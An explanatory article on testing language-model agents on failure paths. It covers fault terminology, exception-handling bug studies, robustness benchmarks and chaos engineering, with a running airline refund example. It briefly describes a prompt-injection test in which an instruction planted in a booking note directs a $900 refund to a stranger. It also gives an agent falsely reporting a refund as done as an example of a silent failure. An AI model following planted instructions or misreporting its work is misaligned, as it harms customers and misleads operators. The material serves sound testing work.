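# Testing language-model agents on failure paths

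## What a failure path is and how an agent comes to be on one

A failure path is the course a computer system takes after something goes wrong, such as when a service does not respond or a record holds the wrong value. Programmers also call it the unhappy path, in contrast to the happy path, where everything works. A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling other programs, known as tools, and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write software, do research and serve customers, and in all of these jobs the tools sometimes break for ordinary reasons unrelated to the agent. Testing an agent on failure paths means causing such failures on purpose and checking what the agent does next.

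### The agent loop

The word "agent" often refers to both the model, which takes in text and produces text, and the harness, the ordinary program code that runs the tools, keeps the record of the conversation and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

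The model writes requests, such as to open a database or move money, and the harness carries them out. The model has only the text it is given and what it learned in training, so if a tool's output is wrong or the harness drops it, the model works from wrong or incomplete information. Correct information can also be lost, because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

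The tools read and change state outside this loop, such as bookings, files and bank balances. This state persists after the conversation ends, and the conversation contains only a partial copy of it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out a common format for tool calls, as part of a standard for connecting models to outside programs. A request contains the tool's name and its arguments. The result contains content and a true-or-false field, `isError`, which marks whether the tool failed. The protocol has no session that ties one call to the next, so if a tool creates a shopping basket and returns its number, the model has to copy that number into every later call that concerns the basket.

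### A run in which nothing goes wrong

An airline's customer-service agent might have three tools for looking up bookings, changing them and issuing refunds. Test designers often use a similar agent with more tools. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has fourteen tools for acting on its environment, including one that transfers the customer to a human.

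A customer writes that she wants to move booking QX47 from Tuesday to Thursday and to get back any difference in fare. The airline's policy allows both. With every part working, the run goes like this:

1. The harness puts the policy, the descriptions of the three tools and the customer's message into a prompt and sends it to the model.
2. The model requests a look-up of QX47. The harness runs the tool, which returns a Tuesday flight at $240.
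3. The model requests the change to Thursday. The tool writes the new flight into the booking database and returns a confirmation with the new fare, $180.
4. The model subtracts one fare from the other and requests a refund of $60. The payment service pays it and returns a receipt number.
5. The model has nothing left to request, so it writes to the customer that she now flies on Thursday and that $60 is on its way.

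The agent's closing message and the airline's records each give an account of what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing agents, distinguishes the two with a similar example. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The two accounts agree in the run above, but much of the trouble on failure paths arises when the agent's message no longer matches the records.

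### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault in terms that researchers now also apply to agents. A system delivers correct service when it does what it is for. A *failure* is the event in which the service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error. A fault can cause an error, which can cause a failure, but a fault can also lie dormant, and an error can disappear before anything uses the value it corrupted.

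The chain also runs from one system into the next. When a component fails, its failure is a fault for whatever depends on it.

Suppose an engineer at the airline sets up a cache, a store of recent copies that makes look-ups faster, and by mistake has it refresh once a day instead of after every change. That setting is the fault. It does no harm until somebody changes a booking and looks it up again the same day, as the customer with booking QX47 does. In the morning she switches from a $240 fare to a $200 one on the same Tuesday flight and gets $40 back. The cache still holds $240, and this outdated figure is the error. In the afternoon she asks the agent for a Thursday flight. The look-up tool fails when it returns $240 instead of $200.

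For the agent, the tool's failure is an external fault. Once the wrong figure enters the prompt, the agent's own state contains an error. The model subtracts $180 from $240, and the airline refunds $60 when it owed $20. That overpayment is the agent's failure, and it is the first event in the chain that an accountant would notice. The wrong fare would have done no harm if the customer had only wanted her departure time. If she had mentioned the morning's refund, the model might have detected the mismatch, and the chain would have ended there.

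Which of these events counts as the fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the airline's engineers it is the cache setting, while for someone testing the agent it is the wrong look-up result. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, place that boundary at the exchange between agent and tool. This is convenient for testers, who can alter what a real database returns instead of breaking it.

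Some failure paths start inside the agent, because the harness has a bug or the model sends a bad request. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a departure date in the past, which the tool rejects with a message that includes today's date. A failure path can also start when nothing is broken. If the refund tool has a limit of $50 and refuses the request for $60, it has delivered correct service, and in the strict vocabulary no fault has occurred in the tool. But the agent can't proceed as it planned, so testers still need to find out what it does next.

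The stale fare is a *quiet failure*, a plausible and well-formed result that is wrong and comes with no warning. A *loud failure* produces an explicit error, such as the message "service unavailable". Faults also differ in *persistence*. A transient fault clears by itself, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one stays until someone repairs it. The right response depends on which kind it is, but the agent often can't tell from the first error message. Retrying makes sense if the payment service is restarting, but is pointless if the airline has withdrawn the refund tool.

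*Recovery* means reaching the correct end state after a fault, by permitted means. If that is impossible, the best result is a *safe stop*, in which the agent leaves no harmful half-finished change behind and reports truthfully what it did and did not do. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* lists the options as using an alternative tool, switching to a manual process, or returning an error and halting. In the booking example, the agent could stop safely by reporting that the flight is now on Thursday, the refund did not go through, and the airline still owes the customer the money.

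### Three kinds of test

Most agent tests check intended use. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, a second language model plays a customer with a goal, and the agent has to serve that customer using its tools and following its policy. The designers write each task so that the policy permits only one outcome, and the score depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent told the customer. The format is still in use, and *J-tau* (2026) adapts it for Japanese.

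Adversarial tests, or red-teaming, add somebody who wants the agent to misbehave. For the airline, a tester might plant an instruction to refund $900 to a stranger's card in the notes field of a booking. The agent passes if it doesn't issue the refund.

In a test of non-adversarial failure, nobody is trying to cause harm. Avižienis and colleagues sorted human-made faults by whether the person behind them meant harm, and defined an attack as a malicious fault from outside the system. Iannillo and colleagues consider only non-malicious faults, which they call "commonplace production problems", such as misconfiguration, brief outages and malformed output. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly study agents under natural variation and incidental faults, and exclude attacks.

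Suppose the airline's agent has passed both the intended-use tests and the adversarial tests with full marks. A customer asks for the usual change, and the agent moves her flight to Thursday, but the refund tool returns "service unavailable". The agent might wait and try again, tell the customer that the airline still owes her $60, or write the same cheerful closing message it would have written if the refund had gone through. Its test results are compatible with all three. The refund tool always worked in the intended-use tests, and the adversarial tests measured whether the agent could recognise and refuse illegitimate requests, whereas every request here is legitimate. Good marks could even be misleading, because a test that rewards only finishing the task gives no credit to an agent that stops short and says so.

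An attacker who forges a look-up result and a cache that serves an old one can put the same $240 into the prompt, and an agent that checked fares against a second source would catch both. A security test that tampers with tool results therefore provides some evidence about quiet failures. But it measures whether the attacker succeeded, and a stale cache involves no attacker. The losses occur occasionally, $40 at a time, and come from customers who did nothing unusual. Iannillo's *ChaosLLM*, an earlier paper on injecting tool failures into agents, argues that attacks on the prompt don't test the failures that come from an agent's tools, memory and control loop. That seems right for attacks of that kind.

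Running more intended-use tests does not close the gap either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. It also cannot distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file.

### Written and improvised responses

In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance what happens after an error and writes that decision into code called a handler. For the refund outage, the handler might wait two seconds, try again, give up after the third attempt and put the refund in a queue for staff. The handler may be a bad one, but anyone can read it, and the same error runs the same lines of code every time unless timing interferes.

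Programmers specify only part of an agent's response to an error, in the harness code around its tools. AWS recommends that this code retry after brief errors, waiting longer before each new attempt. If the second attempt works, the model receives no sign that the first one failed. Other errors reach the model as text, and no programmer has specified what the model writes next.

Whether an error goes to the model or to the surrounding program depends on the toolkit. Genkit's *Agent error handling*, the documentation of a Google toolkit for building agents, has an example tool that looks up an order and throws an exception (the usual way for a program to signal an error) if the order does not exist. The exception ends the agent's turn and the surrounding program takes over, so the model gets no chance to respond. In the version for the Go programming language, the toolkit also discards the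 record of any other tool calls from the same round, including those that succeeded. Discarding the record does not undo the calls, so if one of them moved a flight to Thursday, the flight stays on Thursday. To let the model deal with a missing order, the developer has to have the tool return an ordinary result instead, with a reason and a hint to ask the user to check the number.

Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, which documents that protocol's TypeScript toolkit, describes the opposite default from Genkit's. With one exception, the toolkit catches anything a tool throws and converts it into a result marked `isError`, which the model then reads. If a tool throws an exception with the text "order not found", the response is therefore written in advance under Genkit but improvised by the model under the TypeScript toolkit.

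Model Context Protocol leaves harnesses some choice about which errors to show the model. A harness *should* show errors that arise while a tool runs, and *may* show errors in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. If the airline withdraws its refund tool halfway through a conversation and the model then calls it, one harness can show the model the error while another returns neither a result nor an explanation, and both follow the standard.

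*Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a Model Context Protocol design proposal that is now final, makes a good case for showing a model the error when its input is rejected, since the model can then correct its request without human help. A handler written in code covers only the errors that somebody anticipated. Avižienis and colleagues list this among the limits of fault tolerance, since the faults that occur in operation may not be the ones the designers assumed. A model can read "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", work out what to change and send the request again, even if nobody wrote code for that mistake. However, developers can't read the model's response in advance, as they can read a handler's code.

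The response can also change from one run to the next, because the harness samples the model's output and the same prompt can lead to different text. Once two runs differ in one step, the harness appends different text to each, and they may drift further apart. Anthropic therefore recommends several trials of every task and shows how to calculate the chance that all of them succeed. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that all *k* trials succeed is *p* to the power *k*, which is about 0.42 when *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3. So if the airline's agent handles a refund outage properly three times out of four, and one outage hits three customers, at least one of them will more likely than not get the wrong treatment, even though a tester who tried the outage once would probably have seen a pass.

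Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. If an engineer adds a retry rule to the harness, fewer brief outages reach the model, and a larger share of the outages that do reach it are lasting ones. The team then has to rerun its failure tests, even though the model is the same.

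## What studies of exception-handling bugs found

Programmers often get error handlers wrong. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) traced 198 real failures from the first fault to the damage that users noticed. In more than half of the worst failures, a careful review or a simple test of the error handler would have caught the mistake.

### The 198 failures

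The failures came from five distributed systems, which spread data and work over many machines, or nodes. Cassandra, HBase and Redis are databases, HDFS is a file system, and MapReduce runs large computations. Their developers designed them to keep working when individual machines break.

Yuan and colleagues drew their sample from public bug trackers. They kept tickets from 2010 or later that developers had marked as major or worse. They dropped tickets where the same person had reported the bug and taken on the fix, since those bugs had probably come up in testing rather than real use. They then picked about forty tickets per system at random. Two people separately classified each failure after reading the discussion, logs, code and patch, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

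They counted 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system.

### What was wrong with the handlers

In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error, but the code that handled it was wrong. Developers had nearly always anticipated the error, and the code lacked any check for it in only one case.

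| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
| The handler was unfinished, with a comment such as "TODO" | 2% |
| The handler had a system-specific mistake that any test running it would expose | 23% |
| The handler failed in circumstances its developers had not foreseen | 34% |
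| The error handling was not to blame | 8% |

Yuan and colleagues call the ignored errors, over-broad catches and unfinished handlers trivial mistakes. These mistakes caused 35% of the catastrophic failures, and a reviewer could spot them without knowing how the system works.

One of the ignored errors lost data in HBase. HBase stores a table in pieces called regions and keeps an index of them. When a region grows past a set size, HBase splits it, which involves removing the old region from the index and creating new ones. In this case an unreliable file system caused an exception partway through. In simplified form, the code was:

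```
try {
    split(region)
} catch (any exception) {
    log("split failed")
}
```

The handler, which is the code after `catch`, wrote a line to the log, and HBase carried on. By then the index no longer listed the old region and the new ones did not exist, so the data was gone. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split. A tester could have caught it beforehand by forcing a split on a small table, making the file system call fail, and then trying to read the rows back. Checking only that HBase was still running would have missed the bug, because HBase kept running after the data was lost.

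The over-broad catches did damage by responding too drastically to errors. An HDFS storage node registers with a master node when it starts, and its developers wanted it to shut down if its software version was wrong. But their handler caught every kind of error, so a brief glitch in the master shut down all the storage nodes. An unfinished handler in MapReduce took down a production cluster of 4,000 machines.

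The 34% are harder to prevent. In one case, an HDFS client with faulty memory misread almost every data block and reported each one to the master as corrupt. The master accepted the reports and marked the blocks as permanently damaged for all clients. The handler worked well for ordinary corruption reports, so a test that ran it once would have passed.

The 92% applies only to catastrophic failures, though people sometimes quote it as a share of all failures. Mishandled errors accounted for 25% of the other 150 failures, so the share for the whole sample is roughly 41%. Some gap is to be expected because these systems can survive the loss of a machine, so a fault usually has to get past the error handling before it can take everything down. Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of IBM's MVS operating system that found a smaller gap in the same direction, with faulty error recovery causing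 21% of all failures and 36% of high-impact ones.

### Short sequences and small tests

Yuan and colleagues found that 90% of the failures in the full sample required at most three input events, such as starting a service, writing a file or losing contact with a node. One event was enough for 23% of the failures, two for another 50% and three for another 17%. Three nodes were enough to produce 98% of the failures, although the real systems often ran on far more. Of all the failures, 74% were deterministic, meaning that the right events in the right order always produced the failure.

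As a result, unit tests could reproduce 77% of the failures. A unit test is a small program that runs one part of the code and checks the result. In another HBase failure, the master lost contact with a server, assumed it was dead and began recovering its data from its log. The server then came back, opened a new log and accepted more writes. The master handed the data to a different server without reading the new log, so those writes were lost. On a live cluster, this failure depends on unlucky timing. The developers' unit test starts three processes that stand in for three nodes, performs the steps in order and counts the writes at the end.

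Reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one, though. In 88% of the failures that needed more than one event, the order of events mattered. Fifty possible events give 125,000 ordered sequences of three, and many events lead to failure only when they take a specific form, such as a write to one particular block.

### How far the figures reach

All five systems store or process large amounts of data, and Yuan and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other kinds of software. They give a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points for the full sample. The catastrophic subset has only 48 failures, so its results are less precise. By a standard calculation, 44 out of 48 is compatible with a true share from about 80% to 97%. Of the 48 failures, 21 came from HBase and only two from Cassandra.

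The sample contains only failures that somebody reported. When a handler worked, usually nobody filed a ticket, so the study can't show what share of handlers are bad. Misconfigurations are probably underrepresented too, because users tend to raise them in discussion forums instead of bug trackers.

The definition of "catastrophic" excludes most quiet failures. Users saw an incorrect result in 44 of the 198 failures, but only one of those 44 counted as catastrophic, because a wrong answer seldom locks most users out. An airline system that overpaid refunds by $40 for months would not have qualified. The 92% figure therefore describes failures that stop a service, where the software had an error signal to act on.

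### Testing from the handler backwards

With most tools for testing error handling, the tester starts the system, gives it work and injects errors at various stages. The developers of Hadoop, the project that includes HDFS and MapReduce, had built such a tool. Yuan and colleagues think the failures they studied are probably the ones that tools like it had missed.

A crash in HBase illustrates the difficulty. The master assigns a region to a server, which opens it, and the master records the opening in ZooKeeper, a separate program that keeps shared records. The server then dies, and the master assigns the region to another server, which also opens it. When the master tries to record the second opening, the call fails because the region is already marked as open. The error handler then shuts down all of HBase.

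A tester who kills servers at random would hit this sequence only by luck. It is much quicker to start from the handler, work out what makes the call fail, and cause that failure, which triggers the crash every time. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing this for every handler. They suggest symbolic execution as one way to automate it, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead to a chosen line of code. Working backwards also helps with the 38% of failures that occur only in systems that have been running for a long time, since the tester can directly set up the state that such a system would have reached.

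I find the argument persuasive for the 23% of catastrophic failures where merely running the handler exposes the bug.

It helps less with the 34% where the handler works in most circumstances and the tester has to think of the ones where it fails. Yuan and colleagues also did not compare the two approaches directly. The failures they studied had already survived outside-in testing, so the sample leaves out anything that testing had caught.

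The researchers built Aspirator, a program that checks compiled Java code for the three trivial mistakes without running it. If developers had used it and fixed what it found, they would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. On current versions of nine systems, it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and raised 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of its findings to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

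The 500 bugs and bad practices came from 36,745 handlers, or about 1.4%. Trivial mistakes are rare in other code too. In *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, de Pádua and Shang (2017) detected only 12 unfinished handlers across 16 Java and C# projects. A few bad handlers can do a great deal of harm, so a low count is not very reassuring.

Some of these handlers were empty because a programmer believed the error was impossible. One in HBase contained only the comment "Will never happen", although a large enough number could cause the error and lose data. Others were hard to write well. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (de Pádua and Shang, 2017) found that 22% of the distinct exceptions that could reach a handler had more than one possible source, and that the documentation often did not mention the exceptions. Deadlines also contribute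 to empty handlers. Yuan and colleagues found five when they ran Aspirator on its own code.

### Lost errors, bad retries and missing tests

A handler can only respond to an error that reaches it. In *EIO*, Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues (2008) followed 34 basic error codes through the file systems and main storage drivers of Linux 2.6. Of the 9,022 function calls that could return one of these codes, 1,153 (13%) were in code that discarded it. In file systems, this happened in 19.6% of write-related calls but 4.3% of read-related calls. The discarded read errors all came from fetching data ahead of time, which the system can do again later.

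Dropping an error code hides the failure from the caller. When Gunawi and colleagues made disk writes fail on a file server, the server did not pass the error on, so the client could not detect that its data was not on the disk.

Many of the 1,153 omissions look deliberate, since about 871 of them involved calls to functions whose error codes most callers ignored. Gunawi and colleagues suspect that developers often dropped a code because the file system had no way to recover. If so, passing the error along would not be enough, because the code that received it would also need a way to recover. The count includes some dropped codes that do no harm, but it may also miss errors that are handled badly, since it treats an error as handled if the program checks for it at all.

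Retrying is the most common recovery plan, and it has its own bugs. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied 70 of them in eight Java applications. They fell almost evenly into three groups:

- **Whether to retry (36%).** Hadoop retried after a refusal of permission, which no number of attempts would change, because other code had wrapped the refusal in a more general error.
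- **When to retry, and how often (33%).** Some programs retried with no pause and flooded a server with requests. Others never stopped.
- **How to retry (31%).** HBase failed partway through creating a set of files, tried again without deleting the ones it had already made, and failed on those every time.

Developers' tests were unlikely to find bugs in retry code. Close to 10% of the unit tests ran code that could retry, but only 0.1% to 0.5% of unit tests could inject a temporary error, and most of those only checked that the program caught it. Developers had also cut the maximum number of attempts to two or fewer in about 10% of the tests that covered retry code.

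Wasabi, a tool by Stoica and colleagues, works backwards from the handler. It first finds the places where a program retries, partly by having GPT-4 read the code, and then reruns existing unit tests with an error injected at those places. Injecting the error once tests whether the program recovers cleanly, while injecting it up to 100 times tests whether it ever pauses or gives up. These tests, together with checks of the source code, found 109 previously unknown bugs and raised 82 false alarms. Fault injection is therefore compatible with working backwards, as long as the tester chooses the injection points by reading the code.

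The same neglect extends to testing, where much error-handling code never runs. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) measured test coverage in 27 mature Java libraries. In the median library, tests ran 82% of all instructions but only about 45% of those inside handlers. Even so, the tests detected 68% of the 12,331 faults that Lima and colleagues planted in the error-handling code, for example by deleting a handler.

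In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora (2026) found that 21.4% of the methods run by the test suites of 25 Python systems raised an exception at least once. The median method in this group did so in one call out of ten. But a test can trigger an exception without checking that the program recovers from it.

Error-handling code is also under-tested in work by coding agents. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents and found that this code had the most consistent gaps in testing. Tests missed as much as 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python.

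### What carries over to agents

The harness around a model is ordinary code with exception handlers, so these findings apply to it directly. The percentages don't apply to the model's own responses, but several of the lessons probably do.

Much of the damage in Yuan and colleagues' sample came after the software had correctly reported an error. An agent that reads "service unavailable" from the refund tool and then tells the customer her money is on its way has made much the same mistake as the HBase handler that logged a failed split and carried on. A model also has to decide whether, when and how to retry whenever it reads an error message.

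Small test set-ups should often be enough for agents too, although that is a guess based on databases and file systems. Testers can also force rare events instead of waiting for them. For example, if they can make the harness shorten a conversation early, they don't need one long enough to fill the model's context.

A tester can go through the 2,652 exception handlers in HDFS and check that some test runs each one. Agents have no such list of handlers. Because a model improvises its responses to errors, Aspirator has nothing to scan and testers have no coverage figure to report. The closest substitute is a list of the errors each tool can return, but any of those errors can arrive at many different points in a conversation.

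In one respect, working backwards is easier with a model, because its prompt contains all the information it has about the current task. To test what it does when a refund fails after a successful flight change, a tester can write out that history, add the error and generate the model's next step, without having to break a payment service. The history has to resemble one that the agent would really produce, and if the test continues beyond that step, the booking database has to match the history.

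Agents also lack the determinism that made Yuan and colleagues' simple tests so effective. One test is enough to find a bug that appears whenever the handler runs. But if an agent mishandles a certain error one time in ten, a tester needs 29 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

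## What fault injection and robustness standards ask of other systems

Engineers who build operating systems, aircraft and streaming services have long caused faults on purpose to test their software's *robustness*. The IEEE's 1990 glossary, IEEE 610.12, defined robustness as the degree to which a system or component can function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the vocabulary that replaced the glossary, keeps this definition.

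Both parts of the definition apply to the airline's agent. A blank fare from the look-up tool is an invalid input, and a payment service that takes a minute to respond puts the agent under stress. The stale $240 fare is a harder case because it looks like a valid input.

The definition also assumes that somebody has decided what "correctly" means. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's fault robustness as its success rate with injected faults divided by its success rate without them, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks without faults and 60% with them scores 0.75. If only completed tasks count as successes, stopping safely after a fault lowers the score.

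### Ballista and the CRASH scale

Ballista, a test method from Carnegie Mellon University, needs no definition of correct behaviour beyond not crashing and not hanging. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, applied it to POSIX, a standard set of functions through which programs ask an operating system to do things such as read a file. The method works as follows:

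1. The testers list values for each type of data, some ordinary and some awkward. For whole numbers these include 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the machine can hold. For files they include one open for reading and one that somebody has since deleted.
2. Ballista combines the values for each function. The function `read` takes a file, an area of memory and a length, with 13, 15 and 16 values respectively, so it gets 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests.
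3. For each test, Ballista sets up what the values require, for example by creating the file, and calls the function once in a separate process.
4. It checks whether the process crashed, and a timer catches calls that never return.
5. It removes whatever it set up and moves on to the next combination.

The work of writing tests grows with the number of data types (20) rather than the number of functions (233). A full run took about three hours.

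Ballista mixes ordinary values with awkward ones because one error can hide another. On several systems, a request to write zero bytes returned normally whatever the other values were. An invalid memory address caused a crash only when the length was valid. Similarly, if a tester gives the airline's agent a missing booking and a broken refund tool in the same run, the agent will probably stop at the missing booking and never call the refund tool.

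Kropp and colleagues graded the responses on the CRASH scale, which *Comparing operating systems using robustness benchmarks* introduced. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for the airline's agent.

| Grade | Operating system | Airline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes or hangs | The agent's calls bring down the booking system |
| Restart | The test process hangs | The agent repeats a failing call without end |
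| Abort | The test process ends abnormally | The harness crashes halfway through a change |
| Silent | The function reports no error when it should | The agent reports a refund that did not go through |
| Hindering | The function reports the wrong error | The agent blames the customer's card for an outage |

Across the ten operating systems tested, between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least one test. The average share of tests that a function failed ranged from 10% on AIX to 23% on QNX. On three systems, a single function could crash the whole machine. The averages exclude these crashes because the test records were hard to preserve when the machine went down.

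These rates are better for comparing systems given the same tests than for judging a system alone. They don't predict how often the systems fail in ordinary use, because the testers chose the values and gave each combination equal weight. *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000) reports that simple programs completely crashed Windows 95, 98 and CE, but none crashed Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux. Of the last three, Linux handled errors from system calls better, while Windows NT and Windows 2000 did better on the C library, a collection of standard functions.

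### Looking for more than crashes

The 1998 version of Ballista could not detect silent or hindering failures because it would have needed detailed information about what each function should do. This was a large gap. *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) found that 6% to 19% of tests with exceptional inputs produced no sign of an error, depending on the system. Tests that only check whether an agent's harness keeps running would also miss silent and hindering failures.

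One way to narrow it is to check *invariants*, properties that must hold throughout a run. Testers at Carnegie Mellon recorded the messages inside a robot's software during a normal run, changed some of the values, replayed the messages and checked whether the invariants held. *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) reports 27 bugs in the one commercial or defence system that came with a concrete safety specification. Of these, 22 were detectable only by checking invariants.

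Even a simple invariant, such as a speed limit, needs care. The drone software ArduPilot kept a drone's speed in each direction below the limit but let its overall speed exceed it. With a limit of 4 metres per second, for instance, a drone moving at 3 metres per second both north and east is travelling at about 4.2. In another case, the testers reported that a robot's arm could hit the robot's body. The developers did not fix the bug, and the robot later damaged the tool at the end of its arm beyond repair.

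For the airline, one invariant could be that a customer's payments minus her refunds equal the fare of the flight she holds. In the stale-fare example, she paid $240 and received refunds of $40 and $60, so she has paid a net $140 for a $180 flight. The check catches the extra $40 refunded without relying on an error message, and the tester doesn't have to specify the steps the agent should have taken. It would also flag an agent that stops safely while a refund is still owed, so the tester needs a separate rule for debts that the agent has reported.

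In *TRIPLEAGENT*, Zhang and Monperrus (2018) injected exceptions into Java programs both once and repeatedly, as Wasabi does to test retries. They called a point in the code "sensitive" if the program survived a single exception but crashed or froze when the exceptions continued. They judged the runs by both a general rule, such as not crashing, and one specific to the program, such as downloading a file with the correct checksum.

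### Chaos engineering

Ballista tests one function at a time, but many failures involve several services that each work properly on their own. Netflix began to address this with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. Engineers there and at other companies developed the idea into *chaos engineering*, which means running controlled experiments on a whole system, usually while customers are using it.

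*Principles of Chaos Engineering* sets out four steps. Engineers choose the system's steady state, a measurable output that shows it is behaving normally. They hypothesise that this output will stay the same in both a control group and an experimental group. They introduce a realistic fault into the experimental group, then try to disprove the hypothesis by looking for a difference between the groups. They must also limit the "blast radius", the harm the experiment could do.

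Netflix's main measure is the number of videos that customers start each second. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch videos from the beginning. The hypothesis is therefore that viewers with a broken bookmarks service will start about as many videos as viewers with a working one.

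*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix runs such an experiment. The platform randomly assigns 1% of users to a control group and 1% to an experimental group, and sends each group's requests to its own small copy of the service that calls bookmarks. In the experimental group, every call to bookmarks returns an error. The platform counts successful and failed video starts every second and ends the experiment early if customers suffer too much. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, and concurrent experiments together can affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region.

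The experiments revealed weaknesses. When the platform added about 900 milliseconds of delay to one dependency, all the threads that handled those calls were soon occupied by waiting calls. New calls then got the fallback response, including calls that might have succeeded. The team fixed this by shortening the time limit so that slow calls ended sooner.

A passed experiment covers only the fault that the engineers injected. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The experiment had not covered this because the injection tool could produce only one type of error at each point. Likewise, an agent that copes well with "service unavailable" might do badly when the tool is missing from its list.

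The choice of measure matters just as much. Basiri and colleagues point out that if video stopped working on one rare brand of television, the total number of video starts would barely change. For an airline's agent, the number of conversations that end normally would be a poor measure of steady state, because the agent can overpay refunds and still end every conversation normally. Comparing refunds paid with refunds owed each day would be more informative.

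Practitioners disagree about whether to experiment on real customers. Some favor it because no test environment fully reproduces real traffic and configuration. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) lists data corruption, worse service and financial loss among the risks. A 2025 review, *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, found that some authors consider testing in production essential, while others prefer isolated copies. For agents that move money or delete files, it makes sense to start with a copy, since the airline may never recover a refund that it paid twice.

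Engineers also have to decide which faults to inject. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) describes Phoebe, a tool that injects errors into the calls a program makes to its operating system. Phoebe bases the injected errors on ones that already occur in production. It raises very rare errors to a fixed rate such as 1%, injects fluctuating errors at the highest rate it has observed, and multiplies the rate of steady ones. An airline could do something similar with its logs of tool errors. This keeps the tests realistic, but it can't produce a fault that has never happened, and it would miss most quiet failures because they seldom appear in error logs.

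### Working back from a correct outcome

A system with 100 services has 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible combinations of failed services, too many to test. Random testing wastes effort on combinations that could not affect the user, and expert guesses depend on what the experts think of. *Lineage-driven fault injection* narrows the search by starting from a run that succeeded. *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes it as working out how a good outcome came about and what could have gone wrong along the way.

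QCon's *Monkeys in Lab Coats II*, a set of conference slides, works through a small example. A client wants to save some data, and the correct outcome is that the data survives. The system sends the data out in two broadcasts, and each broadcast reaches two storage machines, A and B. That gives four routes to the correct outcome, one for each pairing of a broadcast with a machine. A fault in either member of a pair blocks that route, so the data is lost only if

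(A or broadcast 1) and (A or broadcast 2) and (B or broadcast 1) and (B or broadcast 2)

where each name stands for the failure of that machine or broadcast. There are 16 possible combinations of these four faults, including no fault at all. The smallest ones that make the formula true are the failure of both machines and the failure of both broadcasts. A tester can skip every single fault, along with pairs such as machine A and broadcast 1, because at least one route would remain open.

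The tester then injects one of the remaining combinations, say the loss of both broadcasts. If the data is lost, the tester has found a bug. If it survives, it must have taken another route, such as a later retry. The tester adds that route to the formula and solves it again, which leaves fewer combinations to test.

At Netflix, Alvaro and colleagues had to adapt this method to a system they could not replay. When several requests used the same set of services, the team treated them as repetitions of a single request. They also could not trust the servers' status codes, since some calls returned "200 OK" when the customer saw an error. They used reports from customers' devices instead, and counted a missing report as a failure because some faults disabled the reporting too. Alvaro and Andrus's *Monkeys in Lab Coats* reports that 200 experiments on the process that starts the Netflix app,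 which involved about 100 services, found six critical bugs.

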